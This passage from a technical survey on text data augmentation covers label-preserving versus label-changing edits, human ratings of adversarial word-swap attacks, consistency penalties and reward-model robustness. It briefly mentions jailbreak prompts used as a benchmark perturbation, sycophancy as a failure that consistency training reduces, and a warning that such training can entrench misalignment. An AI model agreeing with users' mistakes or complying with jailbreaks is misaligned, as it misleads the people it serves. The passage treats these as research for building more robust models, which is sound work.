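*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such a function a labelling oracle. The oracle returns an extra value, $\bot$, for inputs with no sensible answer. This is useful for text because a careless edit can leave a sentence that nobody could label.

The definition doesn't mention meaning. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the label, but Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out an exception. If the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the answer. All four combinations occur:

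| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning stays the same** | Sentiment: "What is the matter?" becomes "What's the matter?" | Dating a text: "why" becomes "wherefore" |
| **Meaning changes** | Claim matching: "as deadly as the flu" becomes "not as deadly as the flu" | Sentiment: "good" becomes "not good" |

### Four hard cases

Negation usually reverses the verdict of a film review. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, give the example of "the movie was good" and "the movie was not good". But the effect depends on what the writer negates. Adding "not" to a remark about where the director grew up doesn't change the verdict. Removing a negation can also make a review harsher. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to reverse the verdicts of reviews,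 and one of them changed "not all of the story makes full sense" to "some of the story makes sense". In claim matching, negation usually keeps the right answer, because a fact-check that settles a claim also settles its denial.

In claim matching, replacing a name keeps the right answer when the name is incidental. Magomere and colleagues give the example of a claim that begins "According to a Harvard study" and later circulates as "According to an Oxford study". But a fact-check that established only that one senator never said a particular sentence does not settle whether another senator said it. In question answering, even the change from Harvard to Oxford changes the right answer if the question is "Which university ran the study?"

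Changing the tense of a programming request changes the right answer in some cases but not others. "Write a function that returns the largest number" and "Write a function that returned the largest number" call for the same code, although the second is clumsy. "List the orders that ship today" and "List the orders that shipped today" call for different filters, so a model that gives the same code for both has made a mistake. Tense often decides the answer in tasks about the order of events.

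Deleting one word can keep the right answer, change it, or leave an example with no right answer. In an inference example from Kaushik and colleagues, the first sentence describes an older man with glasses, and the second, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. If a program deletes "The", the second sentence still contradicts the first. If it deletes "no", the second sentence follows from the first. If it deletes "glasses", the second sentence is incomplete and the pair has no sensible label.

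Calling a whole edit type label-preserving is therefore shorthand for a rate. For edit type $t$ and task $T$, the rate is

$$\pi_{t,T}=\Pr\big[O_T(x')=O_T(x)\big],$$

where $x$ comes from the training data and $x'$ from the procedure for type $t$. It can differ between two datasets for the same task, since deleting a random word is riskier in a six-word question than in a 200-word review.

### Changing the label with the text

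An edit that changes the answer can still make a good training example if someone knows the new answer. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (Harel-Canada et al., 2022) divides all transformations into invariant ones, which keep the label, and sibylvariant ones, which change it in a known way. For example, replacing a verb with its antonym turns "I love pizza" into "I hate pizza" and changes the label from positive to negative. Other sibylvariant transformations blend texts from different classes and split the label between them. Joining 60 tokens about surfing to 40 about machine learning gives a label of 0.6 surfing and 0.4 machine learning. The same transformation can be invariant for one task and sibylvariant for another. Inserting random words rarely affects a text's topic but does affect whether it is grammatical.

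Requiring an edit to change the right answer "in a known way" excludes many edits. With two classes, an edit that makes the old label wrong also determines the new one. Natural language inference has three classes, so ruling out "contradiction" leaves two candidates, and a news topic classifier may have a dozen classes.

Harel-Canada and colleagues trained BERT on six datasets at three sizes, and sibylvariant data gave the highest accuracy in 16 of the 18 settings. With ten IMDB film reviews per class, accuracy was 64.7% without augmentation, 76.2% with the best invariant method and 79.7% with the best sibylvariant one. The comparison somewhat favours sibylvariant methods, because it uses the best of seven of them but the best of only two invariant ones. Most of the winning methods were blends, which teach a model something different from a pair like "love" and "hate".

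Two other lines of work use small edits that change the answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, use them for testing. A contrast set is a handful of inputs close to one test example, with their own correct labels, which usually differ from the original's. One of their examples pairs two photographs with a true sentence, which describes one of them as showing two chow dogs, alike in colour and pose, facing each other. Changing the number to three or the dogs to cats makes the sentence false. Their main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every member right, including the original:

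$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\prod_{(x',y')\in S_j}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y'],$$

where $S_j$ is the $j$-th of $m$ sets. A model that ignores the edit altogether gets half of each two-member set right and has a consistency of zero.

Experts wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, typically spending one to three minutes on each edit. On IMDB reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the edited reviews, with a consistency of 77.8%, while the researchers scored 94.3% and 93.9% respectively. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, was tested on pairs such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where the last phrase belongs to "talks", and "They demanded talks with great urgency", where it belongs to "demanded". Its consistency was 17.3%, so it mostly chose the same attachment regardless of what the phrase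 contained. The parser had not been trained for robustness, so its insensitivity to this meaningful difference came from ordinary training.

Kaushik and colleagues put label-changing edits into the training set. They paid crowd workers to revise film reviews to reverse the verdict while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The result is called counterfactually augmented data because each new text shows how the review would have read if the verdict had been different.

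The benefit comes from the words that workers leave unchanged. Suppose that 100 training reviews contain the word "horror", and 70 of them are negative. A classifier can improve its accuracy by treating the word as a sign of a negative review. If every review gains a revised partner that has the opposite label but still contains "horror", the count becomes 100 negative and 100 positive, and the word no longer predicts the label. Kaushik and colleagues' smaller network, trained on original reviews, scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on revised ones. After training on both, it scored 81.7% and 92.0%. Some of that gain may come from having more examples, but a network trained only on revised reviews did badly on originals (62.5%), which suggests that each half corrects a bias in the other.

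Programs can now write such revisions too. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), training on machine-written revisions gave better results than training on crowd workers' revisions on most test sets from other sources, though not on test sets of revisions that people had written. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) argues that if editors change only one kind of cue, such as adjectives, the model may learn that cue and neglect the others.

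### Too much invariance

Training only on label-preserving edits gives the model evidence that small changes don't matter and no evidence that some do. The model may then generalise too far and keep its answer when a small edit changes the correct one. Tramèr and colleagues call these errors invariance adversarial examples. They are the reverse of the more familiar failure, in which the model changes its answer even though the correct answer is still the same.

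They trace the problem to the use of distance to define which edits are allowed. A distance is aligned with a task if every input with the same answer as $x$ is closer to $x$ than every input with a different answer. When it isn't aligned, any limit on the size of edits excludes some harmless edits, allows some that change the answer, or does both. They also prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the task, since anyone with such a distance could classify every input correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

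In experiments on images of handwritten digits, one of the researchers altered digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 88% of the altered images, at least 70% of the human raters agreed on a new digit. One model had a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any change within that limit, but it agreed with the raters on only 12% of the hand-altered images. The proof was valid, but under the proof the correct answer was still the original digit, even when people now saw a different one. On similar images made by a program, a model with ordinary training agreed with people 51% of the time, and five models designed for robustness agreed with them between 8% and 27% of the time.

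The geometric part of this argument also applies to text. In "the movie was good", changing "good" to "bad" takes three character edits and reverses the label, while changing "movie" to "film" takes five and preserves it. Any edit limit that allows "film" therefore also allows "bad". Measuring distance between embeddings doesn't solve the problem because, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note, words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings, and "good" and "bad" often do.

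A taxonomy of edits partly avoids the difficulty, because it limits edits by rule rather than by distance. A generator that only swaps neighbouring letters will never insert "not". But the digit models became worse at noticing real changes even after training on quite small perturbations, so a model that learns to ignore safe edits might still learn to ignore unsafe ones.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested this for text in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on natural language inference, then attacked them by searching either for synonym swaps that changed the model's answer or for a single antonym swap that left it unchanged. The table gives the attack success rates, so lower is better.

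| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, adversarial (A2T) | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT, random synonyms (SAFER) | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, synonyms and antonyms | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, adversarial (A2T) | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
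| RoBERTa, random synonyms (SAFER) | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, synonyms and antonyms | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

The trade-off exists in text, but it is weaker and less consistent than in the digit experiments. SAFER, which replaces words with random synonyms throughout training, made the models 6 to 11 points more vulnerable to antonyms. Ordinary adversarial training barely changed this vulnerability, and for BERT on a second task, detecting duplicate questions, it reduced the vulnerability from 44.9% to 36.3%. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of swapping in antonyms, they found a trade-off for duplicate questions but no significant one for inference.

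Bad synonyms may partly explain why SAFER hurt performance. Its list consisted of words with similar embeddings, which may well have included some antonyms. If so, the models were learning from some wrong labels. The antonym figures are also probably all too high, because Chen and colleagues assumed that replacing a word with its antonym changes the answer. In their own counterexample, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still supports the same conclusion about outdoor activities if "great" becomes "bad".

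The bottom row for each model is the best argument for using both kinds of edit. This training pulls the embedding of a text towards that of its synonym copy $x_s$ and pushes it away from that of its antonym copy $x_a$, by adding to the usual loss a multiple of

$$\max\big(0,\;d(x,x_s)+m-d(x,x_a)\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between embeddings and $m$ is a margin. The antonym copy needs no label of its own. It is enough to know that the answer changed, which makes the method usable for tasks with many classes. Antonym attacks succeeded much less often than after ordinary training, and clean accuracy hardly moved. The price was that synonym attacks succeeded about two and a half times as often as after SAFER.

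None of this is strong evidence of danger for a team that trains on typos alone. The case for adding label-changing edits is stronger when they look like label-preserving ones, as when swapping in an antonym looks like swapping in a synonym, or negating a claim looks like rewording it.

### What human raters found

Researchers have checked word substitution more thoroughly than any other type of edit, and the results are poor. Morris and colleagues studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that swap words for synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed 4 as the minimum for calling an edit meaning-preserving. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. TextFooler changed one phrase from "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to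 "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) tested whether people still give edited text its original label, which matters for training data. 378 people read short reviews, some of them edited by one of nine adversarial attack programs, and judged whether each was positive or negative. They chose the original label for 71.9% of the edited reviews, compared with 88.8% of the unedited ones. The rate varied by program. It was 85.9% for TextFooler but only 55.4%, little better than chance, for both BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to suggest replacements.

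It would be wrong to conclude that 28% of the edited reviews had the wrong label, because the raters also disagreed with 11% of the labels on unedited ones. Suppose that they were equally reliable on both and that a fraction $q$ of the edits truly reversed the verdict. Then

$$0.888(1-q)+0.112\,q=0.719,$$

which gives a $q$ of about 22%. The same sum gives 43% for BAE and 4% for TextFooler. If the edits instead made some reviews so muddled that raters had to guess, about 44% of all the edited reviews must have been muddled. The truth is probably a mixture, and either way a large share of these texts would make bad training examples.

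TextFooler's results show why it helps to separate labels from meaning. Raters in both studies doubted that its edits preserved meaning, giving them an average of 2.47 out of 4 in the later study, but positive reviews nearly always stayed positive and negative ones negative. Its output is therefore tolerable training data for sentiment classification, even though it paraphrases poorly.

BAE and CLARE probably do badly because a word can fit the context without keeping the original meaning. For example, "lovely" and "awful" both fit "The food was ___". *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) makes this point from its own human ratings. It also finds that a thesaurus often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. In an example from Chen and colleagues, "the whole race of human kind" becomes "the whole competition of human kind".

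The search increases the share of wrong labels. These programs keep an edit only if the classifier changes its answer, and reversing the true sentiment is an easy way to achieve that. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) describes the attacks it tested as "cheating" in this way. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of candidate edits reverse the true label and the classifier correctly changes its answer for 90% of those, while 5% of the harmless edits fool it. Of 1,000 candidates, 18 succeed because the true label changed and 49 because the classifier was wrong, so 27% of the edits kept have the wrong label. With random substitutions from the same list, the rate would stay at about 2%.

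*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a more encouraging result. People's accuracy on edited IMDB reviews was only 2% lower than on the originals. However, the sample was 100 reviews, and full IMDB reviews are long enough to stay clear despite a few bad substitutions, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had people choose the substitutions, and the results were no more natural or faithful to the sentiment than those of the best programs.

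Even a typo can change the right answer, since one letter separates "cat" from "car". Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Robustness in Both Domains* when they trained the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, to ignore one-character edits. Accuracy at classifying unedited images fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. When they barred edits that created a new English word, they recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the gain in robustness.

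### The cost of wrong labels

A low overall rate of label errors can hide a high rate within one edit type. Suppose a team adds 10,000 edited copies to 10,000 clean examples, and 500 of the copies have wrong labels. Those 500 are only 2.5% of the training set, but if they are all among the 2,000 negation copies, 25% of the negation copies are mislabeled.

The 25% figure understates the problem because the errors follow a pattern. If the wrong labels fell at random, the model would still train on three right labels for every wrong one and could learn the correct rule. But in a sentiment dataset built this way, the labels are wrong wherever the negation applies to the verdict, as in "not good", and right where it applies to an incidental remark. If only 300 of the clean reviews contain phrases like "not good", the 500 wrong copies outnumber them, and the training data contains more evidence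 for the wrong rule than for the right one.

A test set from the same generator will then hide the mistake, and training would appear to have worked extremely well. With the same error rate, a model that ignores negation but is otherwise perfect scores 100% on the negation test, while one that handles every negation correctly scores 75%.

### Thresholds, people and verifiers

The easiest safeguard is a similarity threshold, which discards an edited copy if its embedding is too far from the original's. Morris and colleagues used people's judgments to set a minimum cosine similarity (which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way) of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences. TextFooler's limit for words was 0.5. With the stricter limits and a grammar checker, the average score for preserving meaning on one set of film reviews rose from 3.37 to 4.18, but far fewer edits passed. TextFooler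 made 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 training reviews, while the strict version made 825. Training on the larger set slightly lowered clean accuracy and training on the smaller one did not, but neither made the model significantly more robust.

Limits this strict are not standard. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, describe their edits of Bangla text as meaning-preserving and require a similarity of 0.7, with at most 20% of tokens changed in their word-swapping method. They use a different encoder, so 0.7 and 0.98 are not directly comparable, but a 20% cap still allows ten changed words in a 50-word review, and one "not" is enough to reverse its meaning. A more basic problem is that a similarity threshold doesn't depend on the task, so the same cut-off applies to a negated claim whether the label is its sentiment or the fact-check that matches it.

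People can judge the label directly. It is best to have them label the edited text without seeing the original, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did, because a rater who sees both versions may be swayed by their similarity. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.15 per judgement and used three judges for each inference pair. At that rate, checking 10,000 copies would cost $4,500. Checking a sample is much cheaper, but the team needs to sample by edit type. In the example above, 100 copies drawn from the whole set would include about five errors, which a team might dismiss, while 100 drawn from the negation copies would include about 25.

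A language model acting as verifier costs less than people and, unlike a threshold, can take the task into account. Magomere and colleagues' verifier accepted no invalid edits in their small check but rejected many valid ones. The main objection is circularity, because automating label-changing edits usually requires a model that can already do the task, as Gardner and colleagues warned in 2020. This matters less when the verifier is much stronger than the model being trained, as it often is when a team is building a small classifier. But a verifier that misreads negation will approve the most harmful edits. Having people check the negation edits it accepts would reveal these errors.

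A verifier can also label each edited text from scratch instead of only accepting or rejecting it. The team can then correct the 500 mislabeled negation copies rather than discard them, which gives the training set the label-changing examples it lacked.

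## How edited copies enter training, and in what proportion

Once edited copies have reliable labels, a team can use them in four main ways. It can replace some of the original examples with their edited versions. It can keep every original and add the copies with the same labels as their originals. It can add a consistency penalty, a term in the training loss that penalizes differences between the model's outputs for an original and its copy. Or it can train the model to bring its internal representation of the copy, the list of numbers it computes on the way to an answer, closer to that of the original. In each case, the team also has to decide how much weight to give the copies.

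### Replacing and appending

Replacing examples with edited copies and appending the copies both train on the augmented objective given earlier, in which $\lambda$ is the weight on the copies. If a program replaces a random fifth of the examples, $\lambda$ is 0.2. If it appends $k$ copies of every example, $\lambda$ is $k/(k+1)$, so one copy of each gives 0.5.

Appending edited copies to the training set means more training than replacing the originals. Suppose a team has 10,000 reviews and wants half of its training text to contain typos. If it replaces 5,000 reviews with misspelled copies, the set stays at 10,000 examples, and the model never sees the original versions of those 5,000. Appending a misspelled copy of every review gives 20,000 examples, so each pass through the data includes twice as many updates. The extra updates alone can raise accuracy, so a fair test needs a control model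 that trains for equally long on unedited text.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, ran such a control on OpenVLA, a language model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its developers had fine-tuned each version on ten instructions, one fixed sentence per task. In simulation, the model succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with those sentences and 47.6% with a paraphrase, a loss of 38 points. After further training on the same demonstrations with paraphrased instructions, it did 2 points better with a paraphrase than with the original sentence. A control model trained further on the original sentences still lost 32 points. Extra training therefore explains about 6 points of the 40-point improvement, and the new wordings explain the rest.

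A model that ignored its instructions would also be unaffected by paraphrases. To check for this, Li, Tan and colleagues gave the model the instruction for a different task in the same scene, and found that its success depended on the instruction as much as before. A language model had approved all the paraphrases, but one of the researchers judged that 78 of 240 changed the task. When the researchers left those out, the measured losses stayed within their original margins of error.

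### Penalising disagreement

A consistency penalty adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$J_{\text{consistency}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,D\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output, $x'$ is an edited copy of $x_i$, $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model outputs scores, $D$ can be the squared difference. If it outputs probabilities, $D$ is often the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

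Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, compared this penalty with appending for reward models, which score other models' responses. Each of their training examples has a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a score $s$ that the reward model should learn to give. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of every response. Plain augmentation treats the paraphrase as another response with the same score. If $R$ is the reward model, the loss for one example is

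$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+\big(R(x,\tilde y)-s\big)^2.$$

The version with the penalty is

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,\qquad \alpha=10.$$

The second loss never compares the paraphrase's score with $s$, so the two losses can favour different models. Suppose the correct score $s$ is 4. One reward model gives the original 3.5 and the paraphrase 3, and another gives both 3. The augmentation loss is 1.25 for the first model and 2 for the second, so it favours the more accurate model. The loss with the penalty is 2.75 for the first and 1 for the second, so it favours the model that gives both wordings the same score.

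Augmentation also discourages disagreement, though much more weakly. If $a$ and $b$ are the errors on the original and the paraphrase, then

$$a^2+b^2=\tfrac12(a+b)^2+\tfrac12(a-b)^2,$$

so the squared disagreement has a weight of ½ in the augmentation loss and 10 in the other. Nor does the penalty specify which score should move. Training can reduce it by spoiling a good score for the original as well as by correcting a bad one for the paraphrase, and only the first term, with a weight of 1, resists this.

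### reWordBench

Wu and colleagues tested their reward models on an edited version of RewardBench, a benchmark whose items each pair a prompt with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets an item right if it gives the better response the higher score. The 28 transformations fall into three classes:

| Class | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Fixed templates that keep the meaning | Ten quotation marks on each side of the text; spaces around punctuation; a random Twitter handle at the end; a prompt in a simple letter-shift cipher |
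| Naturalistic | Imitations of real noise, which may alter the meaning slightly | Paraphrase; translation into Spanish and back; conversion to speech and back; keyboard typos; a missing word |
| Domain-targeted | Edits for code, mathematics or safety items | Renamed variables; the comment "# bad" after each line of correct code; swapped answer formats; jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to comply with harmful requests |

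Most of the transformations treat both responses alike, so any damage to style should leave the ranking unchanged. Yet all ten of the leading reward models tested lost accuracy, in some cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. One reason is apparently that the models judged partly by format. In every mathematics item in RewardBench, the correct response puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

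Wu and colleagues used only paraphrases for training. They reasoned that nobody can list every way an input might be unusual, and that paraphrases are general and easy to generate. They paraphrased only the responses, because paraphrasing prompts had worked less well in early trials. The training data came from open-ended conversations. The table gives the results for the four parts of the benchmark. Chat Hard contains conversations with subtle differences between responses, Safety tests whether the reward model prefers refusals where they are appropriate, and Reasoning covers code and mathematics.

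| Subset | Training | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| | Augmentation | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 |
| | Penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| | Augmentation | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
| | Penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| | Augmentation | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 |
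| | Penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
| | Augmentation | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| | Penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

The penalty gives the smallest gap between clean and perturbed accuracy everywhere, but much of the narrowing comes from lower clean accuracy. In Chat, clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 90.5% while perturbed accuracy rose from 78.3% to 82.6%, so the drop in clean accuracy accounts for 3.1 of the 7.4 points by which the gap narrowed. In Chat Hard it accounts for more than half of the narrowing. In Safety it accounts for all of it, because perturbed accuracy also fell, from the standard reward model's 75.3% to 73.1%.

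Wu and colleagues suggest that performance in Safety was poor because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. This probably explains only part of the result, because the data contained no explicit code or arithmetic either, yet perturbed accuracy in Reasoning rose by 3.2 points. They also argue that perturbed accuracy is the better guide to quality, because a high clean score may come from irrelevant cues such as the answer format. If so, some of the loss in clean accuracy was worthwhile. But clean accuracy fell least in Reasoning, the category with the known format cue, and most in Safety.

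Compared with plain augmentation, the penalty raised perturbed accuracy by 0.5 to 3.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 2.5. The tradeoff looks worthwhile in Chat Hard and Reasoning but doubtful in Chat, where the reward model gained 1.8 points on edited inputs and lost 2.5 on clean ones. The gains came mainly from transformations other than paraphrasing. In Chat Hard, the average gap on those transformations fell from 17.1 points to 8.9, while the gap on paraphrases fell only from 6.6 to 6.4. A strong penalty may make the scores less sensitive to all wording, including wording that matters, which would also fit the clean losses.

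### Choosing responses with the reward model

People mostly use reward models to improve other models, so Wu and colleagues also tested theirs in that role. A language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. This use is demanding because picking the highest of many scores also selects for the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates a phrase, one of the 64 responses may well contain that phrase. In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the language model on the responses the reward model picked.

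Llama-3-70B-Instruct then compared the results with those from the standard reward model, and preferred the penalised model's in up to 59% of cases. LLM judges tend to favour longer responses, so the researchers repeated the comparison on pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens. The penalised model won 58% and 57% of these comparisons on two sets of prompts when it picked from 64 responses, and 52% after fine-tuning.

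These results are encouraging but not strong. The length-controlled comparisons had only 100 to 250 pairs each, so 52% is indistinguishable from a tie, and 58% is 1.6 to 2.5 standard errors above 50%. The same model wrote the training paraphrases and judged the comparisons, so its biases may have influenced both. The baseline was the standard reward model, so the results don't show whether plain augmentation would have helped as much.

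### Long outputs and internal representations

A reward model returns one number, so disagreement is easy to measure. A model that writes text returns hundreds of tokens, and a penalty averaged over all of them can be small even when the one that matters has changed. If a typo in a medical article changes the dose in a 100-word summary from 5 mg to 50 mg, the summary as a whole hardly changes. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each output into segments and gives more weight to those whose meaning drifts most. On two sets of news articles, the summaries stayed only about as close in meaning to their clean versions as those from SMART, an older method that penalises the output as a whole. The new method did better when the test articles came from a different dataset than the training articles.

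When a model already answers the clean prompt well, its answer can serve as the training target for the edited prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The clean prompt is a multiple-choice question, and the edited prompt adds that the user likes a particular wrong answer. In the output version of the method, the model answers the clean prompt and is then trained to give the same answer to the edited one. This needs no labels, and the targets are as good as the current model's answers, whereas answers saved from an older model can make a newer model worse.

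The other version works on activations, the numbers inside the network. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{edited}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$ for prompt $p$, and $\theta_0$ stands for the model's parameters before training. The average covers all layers and the run of tokens with which both prompts end. Because $\theta_0$ is fixed, only the edited prompt's activations move, which avoids the problem of spoiling the original to match the copy.

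Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help by copying the activations from the clean prompt into the model while it processed the edited one. A small Gemma model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. After training, matching activations and matching outputs worked equally well against sycophancy, but matching outputs worked better against jailbreaks. It is also simpler to implement, so it seems the better default. Both methods assume that the clean answer is good. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that if the model already behaves badly on clean prompts, training for consistency can make the bad behaviour harder to remove.

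Representations can also be the end product, as in the claim-matching system that Magomere and colleagues trained by distillation. *CDAE* (Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) leaves BERT unchanged and trains a small network on top of it. The loss pulls each edited copy towards its original and also pushes it away from other sentences, because with the pull alone the network could minimise the loss by giving every sentence the same representation. Even with 90% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs masked, the network matched 66% of the edited sentences to the right original among 3,000, compared with 16% for the next-best method. The paper does not test whether this helps with any practical task. A sentence missing 90% of its content words has lost most of its meaning, so a representation that barely changes could be a disadvantage.

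### How large a share

*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) varied the share of adversarial examples in the training data for ELECTRA-small, a model with 14 million parameters. The training sets mixed ordinary questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with questions from AddSent, Jia and Liang's set of passages with distractor sentences. The scores are the percentage of answers that match the correct one exactly. The last two columns come from a second round with more varied distractors.

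| Adversarial share | AddSent | SQuAD | AddSent, varied distractors | SQuAD, varied distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.0 | 78.2 | – | – |
| 10% | 64.8 | 63.5 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| 20% | 66.6 | 62.9 | 63.5 | 66.6 |
| 30% | 50.9 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.9 |
| 40% | 47.0 | 48.8 | 49.5 | 51.7 |
| 50% | 45.6 | 44.9 | 52.1 | 52.2 |

The model did best on AddSent when 10% or 20% of its training examples were adversarial. At 30% and above, it did worse than the baseline on both tests. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that such a small model lacks the capacity to learn both kinds of question.

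The amount of training data may explain the collapse just as well. There were only 1,779 AddSent examples for training. Unless some were repeated, a mixture with equal parts could contain at most 1,779 ordinary questions, while one with 20% adversarial examples could contain 7,116. A larger adversarial share would therefore have meant a smaller training set. Even the mixture with 10% adversarial examples lowered the SQuAD score by almost 15 points, which is a large drop to attribute to a tenth of the data. The experiment lacked a control model trained on an equally small set of ordinary questions.

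The second round fits this explanation. It added 715 examples: 217 with paraphrased distractors, 211 with the wrong name, 221 with a negated statement and 66 with a misleading number. For a passage about when the Eiffel Tower was built, the paraphrase type adds "Some might argue it was 1887, though this is debated." With these examples, the AddSent score at an equal mixture rose from 45.6 to 52.1, but the best score, at 20%, fell from 66.6 to 63.5. The recovery could come from variety or from having 40% more adversarial data, which also allows more ordinary questions in the mixture. The drop at 20% is not surprising, because the test contained only AddSent distractors, not the new types.

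When 20% of the examples were adversarial, the score of a larger model, ELECTRA-base with 110 million parameters, rose from 68.9 to 88.4 on AddSent and from 85.5 to 90.0 on SQuAD. With the varied distractors, both scores were slightly lower, at 86.1 and 87.9. Size clearly helped, but Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report only the 20% share for this model, so the result doesn't show that the same share is best at both sizes. The SQuAD scores also need checking, because the researchers report 10,570 ordinary questions in the larger training mixture, exactly the number in the SQuAD development set they used to measure clean accuracy. If these are the same questions, the model was tested on questions it had seen in training.

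Other studies find that much larger shares do no harm. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the researchers applied random typing noise to half of the training items and kept the total number the same. Accuracy on noisy text rose by 1.6 points in Portuguese and 0.8 in English, and accuracy on clean text did not fall. For code models, *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the best balance when 50% to 70% of the data is edited.

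The best share of edited copies depends on the kind of edit. A model still learns most of what it would from a clean question when the question is misspelled, so half the training set can be misspelled with little harm. When a passage contains a planted distractor, the model is partly learning to avoid distractors of that kind, and too many such passages can interfere with learning the task itself. The safest procedure is to keep the clean examples fixed, add edited copies in increasing numbers, and choose the share by accuracy on separate clean and edited validation sets.

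### Noisy instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, studied instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to follow requests. They replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructions in about 123,000 examples with edited versions. They divided the edits evenly among six types: removing common words such as "the", shuffling words, deleting them, replacing them, inserting new ones, and misspelling. They edited only the instruction, such as "Rewrite the given paragraph", and not the paragraph itself.

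The table gives scores on two benchmarks with every test instruction edited. MMLU tests factual knowledge, and BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks.

| Model | MMLU: untuned | Tuned on clean | Tuned on edited | BBH: untuned | Tuned on clean | Tuned on edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
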